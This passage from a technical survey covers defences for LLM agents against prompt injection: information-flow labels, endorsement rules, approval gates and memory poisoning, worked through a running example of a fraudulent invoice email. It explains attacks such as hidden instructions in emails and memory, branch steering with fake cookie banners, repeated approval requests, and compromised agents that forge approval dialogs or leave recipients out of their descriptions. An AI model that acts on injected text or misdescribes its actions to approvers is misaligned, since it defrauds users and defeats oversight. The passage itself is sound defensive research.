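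The user can see from the label why the question appeared, but the label would be the same for an honest invoice and a fraudulent one. Microsoft lists "Approvals are coarse" among the current limitations and asks developers for ideas on how to explain the request better. Also, if a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats data from that tool as trusted and public. If the email tool were unlabeled, no question would appear.

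Kolluri and colleagues built their agent, Prudentia, on top of FIDES, but it can ask the user for an endorsement earlier, before the planner reads a hidden variable. If the user agrees, the planner receives the contents and its context stays trusted. An instruction hidden in an endorsed email then reaches the planner in a context where consequential calls need no further approval. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar request to declassify data because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

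Prudentia reduced the number of interventions on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.9. To get this figure, Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that broke policy in successful runs without attacks and assumed a person would approve each one. The figure therefore measures how often an agent interrupts people, but not how well they would answer.

### Labels that last from one request to the next

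An agent with a memory can receive a false account number on one day and use it on another. *SPA* gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from Acme and keep the details, then says on Tuesday, "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the stored account number lost its untrusted label overnight, the agent would treat it as endorsed.

SPA, the system the paper describes, stores each result in three parts: the value, its label, and a description of what the value represents. The planner sees only descriptions when it writes the plan for a new request. The value returns during execution, under these rules:

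```
retrieve a stored value:   label(x)  =  stored label ⊔ pc
quarantined model:         label(x)  =  pc ⊔ labels of all inputs
tool call:                 allowed only if  pc ⊔ labels of all arguments
                           satisfies the tool's policy
```

Storing a value or having the quarantined model summarize it cannot raise its integrity. Acme's account number, for example, is still untrusted after it has been stored. If the payment tool requires trusted input, a checker rejects the whole plan before any tool runs.

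SPA has no endorsement, so this rejection is final. Turning on the label checks cut task completion from 62.5% to 35.3% on a version of AgentDojo that splits each task over several requests. Attack success fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, because the benchmark's attack, a weak test of delayed poisoning, seldom worked even without the checks. *SPA* names endorsement after an explicit check as one way to recover the lost tasks.

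### The `endorse` operation in LLMbda

LLMbda is a small programming language for agents that Garby and colleagues designed so that they could prove theorems about it. Every value carries a label, written as a set. The label {U} means untrusted, {S} means secret, {U, S} means both, and the empty set {} means trusted and public. Endorsement is an explicit operation with the following rule:

```
endorse e1 e2

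    evaluate e1 to get the target label    ℓ1
    evaluate e2 to get a value             v, with label ℓ2
    return v with the label                pc ⊔ ⟨ℓ1←, ℓ2→⟩
```

The brackets build a label from two halves. The integrity half comes from the target, which the program chooses. The secrecy half comes from the value's old label, which the program cannot choose. The rule then combines the result with the pc. With {} as the target, it gives these results:

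| Label of the value | pc | Label after `endorse` |
|---|---|---|
| {U} | {} | {} |
| {S} | {} | {S} |
| {U, S} | {} | {S} |
| {U} | {U} | {U} |

Endorsement leaves the secrecy half of a value's label unchanged, so a secret password stays secret however often a program endorses it. The third row also shows that a value can become trusted while remaining secret, whether or not its supplier could read it. LLMbda therefore permits the opaque writes that transparent endorsement forbids.

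In the last row, `endorse` has no effect because execution reached it through an untrusted decision. This matters in LLMbda because a language model can write code that the program then runs, and an attacker could get the model to include `endorse` in that code. The code runs with the label of the conversation that produced it. If the model has read the Northwind email, the pc is untrusted, so every `endorse` in the code leaves its value untrusted.

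The protection fails if an earlier endorsement has already removed the label from the email. Code that the model writes after reading the endorsed text runs with a trusted pc, so its own endorsements work. To break this chain, Garby and colleagues suggest a variant that stamps each endorsed value with an extra mark and stops the program if it tries to endorse a marked value again. They also describe a version that endorses only values from a fixed list:

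```
w = endorse {} v          (make a trusted copy)
if w is on the list
    then w                (use the trusted copy)
    else v                (keep the untrusted original)
```

The endorsement has to come before the test of v, because testing v first would make the pc untrusted and the endorsement would then have no effect. Askarov and Myers solved the same problem by having the type checker treat a value as trusted while the check runs. A human gate written in LLMbda would need the same order, because a user's answer about account 4471 depends on what the email contained. Garby and colleagues do not formally describe what either variant achieves.

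### What LLMbda's theorem protects

Garby and colleagues' probabilistic form of noninterference, TIPNI, compares two starting points that look the same to an observer m. Each starting point consists of a conversation C and a program e. The notation ⟦…⟧ₘ stands for the probabilities of the outcomes as m sees them.

```
TIPNI(m):
    if    C0 ~m C1   and   e0 ~m e1
    then  ⟦pc ⊢ C0, e0⟧m   ⌣   ⟦pc ⊢ C1, e1⟧m
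```

The symbol ⌣ marks the two sets of probabilities as compatible, meaning that some third set, adding up to at most 1, gives every outcome at least as much probability as each of them does. Differences can then arise only from runs that fail to finish, so the two sets are identical if every run finishes. If 2% of runs fail to finish from one starting point and 4% from the other, the sets differ by at most the average, 3%.

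The insulated version of the theorem applies to programs that use `endorse`. Under it, TIPNI(m) holds for every observer m who considers only secrecy labels. Secrets do not affect what a public observer sees, apart from whether the program finishes, regardless of what untrusted input an attacker supplies or what the program endorses.

For a plan without `endorse`, label checks also protect integrity, and even a compromised model cannot get an untrusted value past them. Once a plan endorses a value, the theorem does not guarantee that value's integrity, so it does not rule out a payment to 4471 after a careless endorsement.

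### Endorsement on the banking tasks

In Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda, the planning model decides what to endorse, without an approver. It does so when it writes the plan, after practising on invented data and before seeing any real data. The model's authority to endorse comes from the user's request. Garby and colleagues argue that a user who asks the agent to pay the bill in a file has delegated trust to that file, and that `endorse` records the delegation. *Language-Based Agent Control* lets only library code endorse data. Its `Trusted` type marks where data came from, and programs written by the agent cannot create values of that type themselves.

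Randori's 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo cover 144 pairs of a banking task and an attack, each run three times with each of three models. Only two attacks succeeded, and both involved the altered payment file and GPT-5.2. This result overstates how well the label checks work, because in 97 of the 144 pairs the attack needs a tool call that the plan would never contain. In the other 47 pairs, where an attack could plausibly work, the agent resisted 421 of 423 runs. With GPT-5.2 and no attack, it completed 75% of the tasks, twice CaMeL's rate with policies on. Randori's tool policies are somewhat looser than CaMeL's, which may account for part of that difference.

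### PerMIT's memory interface

Jiang and colleagues designed PerMIT for agents with long-term memory. A person or a model makes the endorsement decision at a gate. A protected model plans and calls tools, and it reaches memory only through surrounding software, which the paper calls the harness. Only text the user typed and values someone confirmed at the gate count as trusted. Everything tools return is untrusted, including error messages. A quarantined reader can search untrusted memory but cannot call tools.

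The protected model can perform seven memory operations:

| Operation | Effect | What the protected model receives |
|---|---|---|
| `write` | Stores a note that the model composed | An acknowledgement |
| `recall` | Looks up a stored item | The text if it is trusted, otherwise a handle |
| `fill` | Has the reader search untrusted memory for a value | A handle |
| `crystallize` | Has the reader summarise untrusted memory in a fixed format | A handle; the summary stays untrusted |
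| `display` | Shows content to the user | An acknowledgement |
| `confirm` | Asks at the gate about an exact value for a named tool | The decision and, after a yes, access to a trusted copy |
| `evict` | Deletes a stored item | An acknowledgement |

A handle is a placeholder that the model can pass to a tool but not read. Even a search that finds nothing returns a handle of the same form, so the model can't learn about untrusted memory from whether a search succeeded.

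If the model puts a handle into a tool call, the gate always prompts the user to confirm. The prompt shows the exact value, the tool, the user's original instruction and the source. It separates facts the harness has established, such as "this came from a tool", from claims in the source itself. If the user approves, the harness creates a new trusted copy for use with that tool, and the original stays untrusted. If the user declines, the call does not run. The model can also write an argument directly, but a sensitive tool accepts it only if it matches, byte for byte, something the user typed or confirmed for that tool.

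### PerMIT's two theorems

The first theorem, Action Integrity, concerns every argument v that reaches a sensitive tool t:

```
either  the user typed exactly v,
or      the user accepted exactly v for t, during this call or earlier
```

The guarantee holds under any attack and however the two models behave. It assumes that labels reflect where data came from, nobody alters stored items, the display shows what the tool will receive, and a person who accepts a value intends that exact value for the named tool.

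Reasoning Integrity compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, whose untrusted content may differ in any way:

```
DT(ρ1) = DT(ρ2)   ⟹   Beh(ρ1) = Beh(ρ2)
```

The complete display transcript (DT) records everything the user saw from untrusted sources, including previews, and every decision. The protected model's behaviour (Beh) consists of its memory operations, tool calls and replies. If two runs have equal transcripts, their behaviour is equal. The theorem keeps the first three assumptions and drops the one about what the user intends. It also requires both runs to start from the same trusted state and have the same typed input, random choices, event timing and length.

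The proof goes step by step. While the two runs' histories match, the model's next operation is the same in both. If that operation displays nothing, it returns a fixed reply, a handle, or trusted text, each of which is the same in both runs. If it displays something, the display and the decision are the same in both runs because the transcripts are equal, so the reply is also the same.

Suppose one version of the Northwind email contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox, and another does not. If both versions lead to the same displays and the same answers, the hidden instruction has no effect on what the agent does. If the versions contain different account numbers, the displays differ, and the theorem allows the payments to differ too. Under the theorem, an attacker can affect the agent only by changing what the gate displays or how the approver answers, so the security of the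 agent's memory depends only on those displays and answers. An auditor can read both in the log, but an attack that is displayed can still do harm.

### What a PerMIT approval does not fix

An approval in PerMIT covers an exact value and a named tool. Jiang and colleagues list what it leaves open:

- **Argument position.** The harness does not record whether the user approved a number as the payee's account or as the payment reference.
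- **Task.** A later request can reuse account 4471 without a new question.
- **Purpose.** An account approved for an invoice is equally acceptable for a refund or a deposit.
- **Time.** The approval has no expiry date.
- **The other arguments.** The agent can combine 4471 with any amount that the user has typed or has approved for the same tool, even if the user never saw the two together.

These gaps come from a decision to avoid asking users repeated questions. TMA-NM, a system that Yedidel Louck developed at about the same time, requires a new approval for each concrete action. How much an approval should cover is a separate design question, but both PerMIT theorems hold despite all five gaps.

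### Results on Trojan Hippo

Trojan Hippo is a benchmark for attacks that plant a dormant instruction in an agent's memory and take effect in a later session. Jiang and colleagues placed these instructions in untrusted memory and ran the agent. They also directly tested the path from the quarantined reader to the tools. The table compares PerMIT with an undefended agent that retrieves relevant text from an ordinary memory.

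| Attack success rate | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended retrieval | 0% | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| PerMIT, gate accepts everything | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| PerMIT, the agent's own model decides | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PerMIT, a small Qwen model decides | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the improvement for Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.4 came from keeping untrusted text away from the planner, since it appeared even when the gate accepted everything. A gate that could refuse values stopped the remaining successful attacks, but it also refused harmless values. Across these four models, the agent's own model rejected 9% to 14% of legitimate requests when used as the gate, and the two small Qwen models rejected 8% to 32%.

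No person responded at the confirmation gate in these tests. One configuration simulated a user who is always right. It also had no successful attacks, but that follows from how Jiang and colleagues defined it. They leave open how well the model approvers would resist an attacker who keeps adjusting the text to get past them.

### Approvals that accumulate across users

PerMIT also has a shared tier, where people pool their decisions. Each approval is a signed record that applies only to that exact content and tool. Once N different identities have approved an entry for a tool, the entry becomes "community-confirmed", and later users can use it without being asked to approve it. A qualifying rejection freezes the promotion and sends the entry to a panel of up to k later users. If m of them accept the entry, promotion can resume. If enough reject it, the harness removes it from the shared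 tier.

Jiang and colleagues bound the chance that a poisoned entry gets through in one attempt:

```
P(promotion)  ≤  (1 − q_pre)^(N−f)

                 k−f_s
              +    Σ     C(k−f_s, h) · (1 − q_pan)^h · q_pan^(k−f_s−h)
                h=m−f_s
```

The attacker controls f identities, of which f_s can sit on panels, and h is the number of honest panel members who accept the entry. q_pre and q_pan are the lowest rates at which honest reviewers catch poison at the gate and on the panel. The first term is the chance that all the honest reviewers miss the poison. For example, if N is 10 and the attacker controls three identities, seven honest people must miss it. If each catches it half the time, regardless of what the others did, the term is (1/2)⁷, or about 0.8%. The second term is the chance that enough honest panel members wrongly accept the entry. This term does not contain N,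 so requiring more approvals eventually stops helping.

In a simulated community of 120 users, sharing reduced the number of approvals per user by 2.36 on average, or 38%. In a live test with up to 90 agents and no people, none of 12 planted entries reached community-confirmed status. The bound depends on how well reviewers catch poisoned entries, and the simulations confirmed that correlated mistakes raise the risk. If many customers receive the same false notice of Northwind's new account and have nothing else to go on, they are likely to make the same mistake. However many of them approved the account, their approvals would add no evidence about who owns 4471. The shared tier also does not preserve the personal form of Action Integrity, since a tool can receive a value that its own user neither typed nor approved.

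### The Northwind payment in both systems

Suppose Randori had an inbox tool beside its banking tools. From the words "pay the Northwind invoice in my inbox", the planner might write this code before opening any email:

```
email   = find_northwind_invoice()                     {U}
details = quarantine("extract the payment details",
                     email)                            {U}
account = endorse {} details.account                   {}
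send_money(account, details.amount, ...)
```

Randori's `send_money` requires a trusted recipient but not a trusted amount, so £1,840 passes without endorsement. The planner wrote the code from the user's request alone, so the pc is trusted and the endorsement takes effect. The agent pays 4471 without asking anyone.

Without `endorse`, `send_money` would stop. The planner could also have taken the account from the supplier records. The agent would then pay account 2093, which is correct unless Northwind really has changed banks. The user's sentence doesn't determine which of these programs the planner should write.

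In PerMIT, the agent searches the inbox and receives handles for the account, the amount and the reference. It requests `pay` with the three handles, and the gate shows the user their exact contents and sources. The agent proposed the payment without reading the email, so the pc is trusted here as well. But the agent can't read 4471, so it can't warn the user that this number differs from 2093, the account on file. The gate has no rule for showing 2093 either. If 2093 came from a tool that reads the supplier records, PerMIT treats it as untrusted too, unless the user once typed or confirmed it.

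| | LLMbda | PerMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Who endorses 4471 | The planning model | The user, or a model standing in |
| What the endorser has seen | The user's request | The request, the number and its source |
| If 4471 is Northwind's new account | The agent pays | The agent pays if the approver accepts |
| If 4471 is a criminal's account | The criminal receives £1,840 | The criminal receives £1,840 if the approver accepts |
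| A later payment to 4471 | The next plan must endorse the number again | `pay` accepts the number without a new question |

Both designs keep the email's sender from deciding whether an endorsement is attempted, but only PerMIT lets the endorser reject this particular number.

### What the proofs cover

Garby et al. and Jiang et al. checked their central theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. LLMbda's verified interpreter also queries the model and runs the agent, so there is no separate implementation that could differ from the verified design. The proofs don't cover external tools and data sources, so the developer still has to label those sources correctly and place a check at every sensitive tool.

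Lean proofs cover PerMIT's single-user core for runs of any length. The results about the shared tier, including the bound on promotion, have written proofs that aren't checked in Lean. The Lean proofs also don't establish that a deployed harness matches the model, and the theorems don't cover timing or a compromised harness.

Neither LLMbda nor PerMIT proves the assumptions about the gate. LLMbda has no human gate, and PerMIT assumes that the display is faithful and that anyone who accepts an action intends it. Jiang and colleagues note that a model acting as approver can violate the assumption about intent. A deceived person may still satisfy it, because someone who approves 4471 in the belief that it belongs to Northwind does intend to send money to 4471. Every assumption of Action Integrity then holds, even though the money goes to a criminal.

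## When an attacker influences which question is asked

An approver can answer every question correctly and still help an attacker if untrusted data determined which questions came up. The sender of the Northwind email could influence the question in four ways.

| What the email influences | Example | Why a sensible answer doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent asks | The plan consults the user only if the supplier has changed banks. A quarantined model answers that from the email, which claims that nothing has changed. | The user never gets to answer |
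| When it asks | An "urgent" flag brings the question forward to today. Tomorrow Northwind warns its customers about a hacked mailbox. | The user has only today's evidence |
| How often it asks | After each refusal, the agent proposes the payment again with a new reference | One mistake is enough |
| Which options it offers | "Pay 4471 or 9058?", where the criminal owns both accounts | Either choice pays the criminal |

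All four are failures of robustness. A gate can be tested for them by assuming the approver has a fixed answer to every possible question and changing only the email. If the email determines which answers the system collects, its sender helps make the decision, however good the answers are. LLMbda's pc rule makes an endorsement ineffective if untrusted data influenced whether it runs, but it doesn't restrict the options offered to the approver.

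### What a choice between options is worth

An attacker who controls a choice among k options can cause at most k different outcomes, which amounts to log₂(k) bits of influence:

```
2 options                         log2 2      =   1 bit
3 suppliers on file               log2 3      ≈   1.58 bits
any eight-digit account number    log2 10^8   ≈  26.6 bits
```

The bits from successive choices add up, so two choices, each among three suppliers, allow nine outcomes, or 3.17 bits. The bound holds only if someone trusted wrote the options. In "Pay 4471 or 9058?", the sender wrote both options, so the bound of one bit (log₂ 2) greatly understates the sender's influence.

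Counting bits also ignores how harmful each outcome is. An attacker who chooses among three suppliers' recorded accounts can at worst send the money to the wrong supplier, while an attacker who controls only the single bit that selects between accounts 2093 and 4471 can send it to a criminal.

### What repeated requests achieve

Suppose an approver wrongly approves each of an attacker's requests with probability 0.05, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of twenty requests gets through is:

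```
1 − (1 − 0.05)^20  =  1 − 0.95^20  ≈  0.64
```

An approver who is right 95% of the time will still, more often than not, approve at least one malicious request if the attacker can trigger enough of them. This assumes that each decision is independent, which is a simplification. Someone who remembers refusing a payment may refuse it again, while a tired approver may stop reading.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulated an agent whose only protection was a human reviewer. An attacker had full control of the model and kept trying new variants of a call. Even when the reviewer never tired and missed each harmful call with probability 0.1, severe actions went through in 92.6% of episodes. That is about the chance that a reviewer with this error rate would miss at least one of 25 independent harmful requests.

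The proposed remedy is an approval budget, where software refuses every request after a fixed number in one episode. Under the default assumptions about fatigue, the share of episodes with a severe action fell from 100% without a budget to 73.2% with a budget of four requests, 37.4% with two and 17.3% with one. When a strict monitor first limited the agent to calls that the task needed, no severe action went through, with or without a budget. The reviewer's error rates are assumed rather than measured in people, so these figures only illustrate the arithmetic. An attacker can also block a legitimate payment by using up the budget before the real request arrives.

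In the simulation, requiring human approval for only the most severe calls changed nothing, because the monitor had already blocked the harmful ones. When approval also covered milder calls that untrusted content might have influenced, average harm under the same attacker fell from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale.

### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted data

If the agent settles its plan, including its questions, before it opens the email, the sender can't add a question. This is harder for agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard, because the planner can't know what the screen will show. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planner write out every branch in advance:

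1. The planner writes a program with branches for the situations it expects.
2. When the program reaches a branch, a quarantined model describes the screen.
3. Another quarantined call compares the description with a condition in the plan, such as "is a cookie banner visible?", and returns true or false.
4. An interpreter takes the matching branch.

These programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches. A question that lies outside every branch comes up whatever the email contains.

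The attacker can still influence the answer at a branch. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering and demonstrate it with a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan contains a branch for dismissing cookie banners, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site without taking any action outside the plan.

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, measured how much protection a fixed plan gives by running 74 attack configurations against the planner of Foerster and colleagues and an ordinary agent that picks each step after looking at the screen. The attacks succeeded in 87.8% of cases against the planner and 90.5% against the ordinary agent. These results show that when a fixed plan has branches, an attacker can still choose which one the agent takes. Because the benchmark targets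 branch steering, they don't show that fixed plans are useless against injected instructions.

COBRA, the system built by Zingrillo and colleagues, sets limits on each branch before the agent sees any untrusted data. They specify which sites and tools the branch may use and which values it may send. Software then checks outgoing web requests and tool calls, since a click alone doesn't show what it will do. COBRA stopped all 199 attack cases in the full benchmark and kept 97% of the utility on harmless runs. However, a language model writes the limits and can get them wrong. Of 30 sets that the researchers compared with their own annotations, 28 were right, one blocked an authorised operation and one allowed an unauthorised one. COBRA also doesn't verify that a branch condition is true or count repeated operations, so an email might still trigger a permitted payment twice.

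If the request lacks a value that matters for security, COBRA can also ask the user for it during planning, when no attacker can affect the question's wording or timing. It did so in 20 of 22 cases with a missing value, and asked no unnecessary questions in 11 cases where the request was complete. In a further test on 11 tasks, the agent completed ten when a simulated user typed the missing value, and no attack succeeded. When the user instead told it to use the record on file, it stopped safely on all 11 and completed none. An early question therefore works best if the user knows the answer, but few people remember values such as a supplier's account number.

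### Limiting an untrusted value to a typed slot

A payment can use an untrusted value safely if the rules restrict where the value may go and how large it may be. *Trident* (2026) does this with policy templates, which are rules with a parameter that the agent fills in later. Adapted to the running example, its payment template would be:

```
permit one call  pay(account = θ, amount ≤ £2,000)
    θ        must come from the record of a supplier on file
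    amount   may come from the email
```

An administrator writes the template before deployment. At the start of the task, before the agent reads any email, a model may select the template and tighten it, for example by lowering the cap, but can't loosen it. The agent then looks up Northwind, and ordinary software sets θ to the account in the supplier record, 2093. The number 4471 can't fill the slot, because it comes from the email.

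The sender can still inflate the amount. At worst, the user pays the real Northwind £2,000 instead of £1,840 and has to ask for £160 back. The limit of one call matters as much as the cap, since ten payments of £1,900 would each pass a rule that limited only the amount.

### Trident's influence budget

Templates work when the administrator can foresee the kind of action. Some requests leave more open, such as "take care of what the caterer's email asks for", and the agent can't plan those without learning something from the email. Trident measures how much it learns. It divides the work among three models:

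| Model | What it reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The request, tool definitions and approved answers | Proposes actions |
| Data model | Untrusted text | Answers the planner's questions, without access to tools |
| Policy model | The request, the administrator's rules and tool definitions | Writes the rules for the task |

The reference monitor, which is ordinary software, checks every output. The planner learns about an email by sending the data model a question with a fixed set of possible answers. Whichever answer comes back, the monitor counts log₂ of the number of possible answers against an influence budget β. Free text and amounts don't count against the budget because they stay sealed, and the planner can only pass them on unread.

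A separate feedback budget, σ, covers the signals "OK" and "FAIL". If hidden data or the user's decision could affect such a signal, it costs one bit. For the Northwind email, with three suppliers on file, the charges would be:

```
does the email contain an invoice?         log2 2     β:  1
which supplier on file sent it?            log2 3     β:  1.58
what is the amount?                        sealed     β:  0
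did the data model's reply succeed?                   σ:  1
did the payment succeed?                              σ:  1

possible courses of action  ≤  2^(2.58 + 2)  =  2 · 3 · 2 · 2  =  24
```

In general, the attacker can bring about at most 2^(β+σ) different traces, where a trace is the sequence of the planner's proposals, the monitor's replies and the executed calls. The proof depends on the planner's next step being determined by its trusted inputs, its random choices and the replies so far. A reply with r possible values multiplies the number of possible sequences by at most r, and counting the reply as log₂ r bits against the budgets keeps the total within 2^(β+σ). If both budgets are zero, no email can change the trace. The proof, which is machine-checked in Lean, holds the user's answers fixed, so it limits which questions an attacker can bring about but doesn't cover an attacker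 who persuades the user to answer differently.

Fixed rules determine when the monitor asks the user:

1. If a call breaks the administrator's rules, the monitor denies it without asking.
2. If a call satisfies those rules and the rules for the task, it runs.
3. If a call satisfies the administrator's rules but breaks a rule for the task, the monitor asks the user and labels each argument. It skips the question if all the inputs are trusted.
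4. An approval covers that exact call once. Only the user can request a broader permission, which still can't exceed the administrator's rules.

If the administrator allows payments only to accounts on file, the user is never asked about a payment to 4471, however often the agent proposes it. For other calls, σ limits the number of questions, because each reply that could depend on the user's decision uses up one bit.

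*Trident* reports tests of four language models on 45 tasks, almost all of which let the content of a message or file determine part of the plan. The models completed 54% to 74% of the runs under attack. When every request was approved, 3.4% to 4.8% of attacks succeeded. No attack succeeded when a simulated user, representing the best case for a human reviewer, rejected every request that showed the attacker's call.

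The budgets did not affect these results because the test set them too high to take effect. The protection came from sealing the text, the rules and the simulated user. The median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. Even 24 bits in total would allow up to 16.8 million traces. A small budget gives a stronger bound but lowers completion. In a replay of the runs with GPT-4.1, capping each budget at 32 bits cut completion from 54.2% to 49.0% and successful attacks from 4.1% to 3.1%.

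### The robust endorsement rule

Caps and budgets limit what a wrong value can do, but they don't test whether the value is right. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes an agent, SA-CUA, that tests values against independent evidence, with no person involved. Its planner sees the screen with every untrusted region blacked out. A quarantined model reads those regions and returns values in a fixed format, such as an email address or a date. The planner can't read a value, or use it in an action with consequences, until the value has been endorsed.

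Under their rule, a candidate value may influence only whether it matches the expected value. It must not influence the expectation or the procedure that compares the two:

```
1. derive the expectation E from trusted sources alone
   (whatever derives E never sees the candidate v)

2. compare v with E by a fixed procedure, with no model's judgement

3. if v matches E:   v becomes trusted, and the planner can see it
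   otherwise:        v stays untrusted and hidden
```

E can be one value, a list of values or a pattern. Asking a second language model "is this the right package?" would break the rule, because a candidate such as "this-is-the-right-package" can influence the model's answer. Askarov and Myers' checked endorsement already required a check to read only trusted data and the value being checked. Seip and colleagues also keep the value out of the step that forms the expectation.

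An attacker who changes v can't change E, so supplying a value that doesn't match E only makes the endorsement fail. How much the attacker controls depends on the size of E. If E is one account number, the attacker controls only whether the check succeeds, which is one bit. If E lists k values, the attacker can choose any of them or force a failure, which is log₂(k+1) bits. If E is a pattern that every version number fits, the attacker can choose an old version with known flaws.

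SA-CUA offers the planner several kinds of check:

| Check | A value passes if |
|---|---|
| Task | The user's instruction contains it as a whole term |
| Recall | A model names the same value from memory, without seeing the screen or the candidate |
| Expected | It is on a short list that the planner wrote from trusted information |
| Shape | It has the right form, such as that of a version number, and meets any limit in the task |
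| Website | A link leads to the same site as the email's sender, or a host is on the operator's approved list |
| Registry | It appears in a software index where only trusted maintainers can add names |
| Listing | It appears in an official list on an approved site, such as a list of releases |
| Crosscheck | A model that doesn't know the candidate finds the same answer on an approved site |
| Procedure | Software splits a command into parts, and its program and arguments pass their own checks or match a trusted task or page |
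| Screen element | The author matches a trusted identifier exactly, or the item is a known control of the application |

The last check reveals only part of the screen. For a message, it shows the author's row but doesn't endorse the contents. If one check fails, a planner can also try another, so a value may need to satisfy only one of several expectations.

The choice of trusted sources also matters. Seip and colleagues treat GitHub as an authority on which software repository is the right one, even though strangers can publish there, because some of their tasks would otherwise be impossible. An attacker who could manipulate the source would also control the expectation.

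### How well robust endorsement worked

Seip and colleagues tested SA-CUA with two planning models, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.6-Luna. In 78 of the tasks under attack, the attacker replaced a value the task needed with another of the same type, such as a lookalike email address. They compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and the fixed-plan agent of Foerster and colleagues. Each cell gives the result for Qwen first and GPT second.

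| | Unprotected agent | Fixed plan | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution attacks that succeeded | 43.6% / 38.5% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Tasks completed under those attacks | 53.4% / 60.3% | 18.8% / 29.5% | 50.9% / 69.2% |
| Harmless desktop tasks completed | 58.3% / 58.3% | 8.3% / 8.3% | 30.6% / 38.9% |
| Harmless web tasks completed | 90.9% / 91.9% | 9.1% / 19.2% | 50.5% / 49.5% |

SA-CUA kept far more utility than the fixed plan, but it failed at roughly a third to a half of the harmless tasks that the unprotected agent could do. Endorsement only partly explains the zero attack success rate. When Seip and colleagues removed the endorsement checks and action blocks and let the planner read the returned values, only 3.8% of substitution attacks succeeded with Qwen, because hiding the untrusted text from the planner had already stopped most of them.

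In one group of tasks, which resembles the Northwind case, the agent has to collect invoices from named suppliers, and a fake invoice comes from acme-suppliers.com instead of acme-supplies.com. A trusted file on the user's computer lists the open invoices and the addresses they should come from, so the agent can compare the sender with the list. SA-CUA resisted these attacks but completed only 8% and 36% of the email tasks, which often take many steps in a masked mailbox. The comparison also covers only the sender's address, so it doesn't protect against a criminal who has taken over Acme's mailbox.

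### Tasks that allow no endorsement

If a value appears only in untrusted content, there is nothing to check it against. Seip and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to send $100 to Whole Foods Market, using "the correct account number for the recipient", when the number appears only on an untrusted page. The unprotected agent makes the payment, but SA-CUA doesn't. Even a better check couldn't verify the number without another source. The agent may still report the number to the user, because reporting it doesn't move money.

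A request to find a laptop that meets some condition and buy it can fail for the same reason, since the seller's description is often the only evidence that it does. The request "follow the instructions on screen" is worse, because it leaves the whole task to whoever wrote those instructions. SA-CUA checks requests before it starts and sends such a task back to the user for more detail. The user has to describe the value well enough for a check, but doesn't have to name it. "Install the package that prints colored output to the terminal" is specific enough, because the planner can work out the package's name without the web page.

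### Two questions about the Northwind account

Suppose the gate displays the question "Pay 4471?" The email caused the question and supplied the number. If the email had contained 9058, the gate would have displayed "Pay 9058?" instead, and the supplier records would not have affected either question.

Under the robust endorsement rule, trusted code looks up Northwind before the agent opens the email and sets the expectation to 2093. The user named Northwind, so the sender had no influence on which record the code looked up. The outcome then depends on the email as follows:

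```
email gives 2093  ->  match: the account becomes trusted
email gives 4471  ->  "this differs from the account on file, ending 2093"
email gives 9058  ->  "this differs from the account on file, ending 2093"
```

The sender can trigger the warning but can't request payment to another account without triggering it. An email that gives account 2093 doesn't trigger the warning, but the money then goes to Northwind.

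If trusted code offers only "pay 2093" and "hold the payment" below the warning, neither option pays the criminal. If it adds "pay 4471 anyway", the criminal can again succeed if the approver makes a mistake. At the error rate above, at least one of twenty such emails would succeed with probability 0.64, whereas allowing only one of these questions would keep the probability at 0.05. Reading about the mismatch may make the approver less likely to make the mistake, but that depends on the person and isn't part of the guarantee.

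### Legitimate new payees

A firm that accepted only accounts on file could not pay a new supplier, or an existing one that had changed banks. This objection already applied to Clark and Wilson's certified procedure.

One reply is that the rule requires independent evidence, which can come from somewhere other than the old record. If Northwind confirms the change by telephone, the user can update the record so that the next check passes. In Trident, the administrator's rules may allow only accounts on file. The user couldn't override those rules with an approval, so someone would need to add the new account to the records. Another reply is that holding an honest payment for a day annoys a supplier, which is less harmful than sending a criminal money that may be impossible to recover.

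These replies work only if the evidence is independent. A clerk who copies 4471 from the email into the supplier records makes an untrusted number look trusted, and every later check will pass. The same happens if the agent asks for the account during planning and the user types in the number from the email. Some new payees have no history outside the invoice, so there may be no known phone number to call. Seip and colleagues accept that their agent can't complete such tasks and call restrictions of this kind "the price of safety". The restriction is a minor burden for a firm that adds a few suppliers a year and can telephone each of them. A business that regularly pays new payees would have to find another source of evidence or keep its caps low enough to absorb the losses.

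## What the approver is shown

An approver can judge only what the gate displays, and in many agents the model writes that text. The agent in the Northwind case might ask for approval like this:

```
displayed:   "Pay Northwind's £1,840 invoice to their usual account?"
to be run:   pay(account ending 4471, £1,840, reference)
```

A user who answers yes endorses the displayed sentence, which describes a payment to 2093. The user was not asked about a payment to 4471, so they have made no decision about the call that will run. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) cites published findings that an attacker who controls a coding agent can forge its approval dialogs.

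A description can also mislead by leaving something out. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. A compromised agent adds a blind copy to an outside address, then describes the email accurately but omits the copy. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved the email when shown that description, and all refused when the display listed both recipients.

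Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, write the problem as a formula. Let θ(a) be the true details of an action a, such as its recipient and amount, and let I be the user's typed instruction. The description σ that the user sees usually comes from a label ℓ on a web page and text m that the model wrote:

```
usual dialogs:    σ = f(ℓ, m)
the remedy:       σ = g(θ(a), I)
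```

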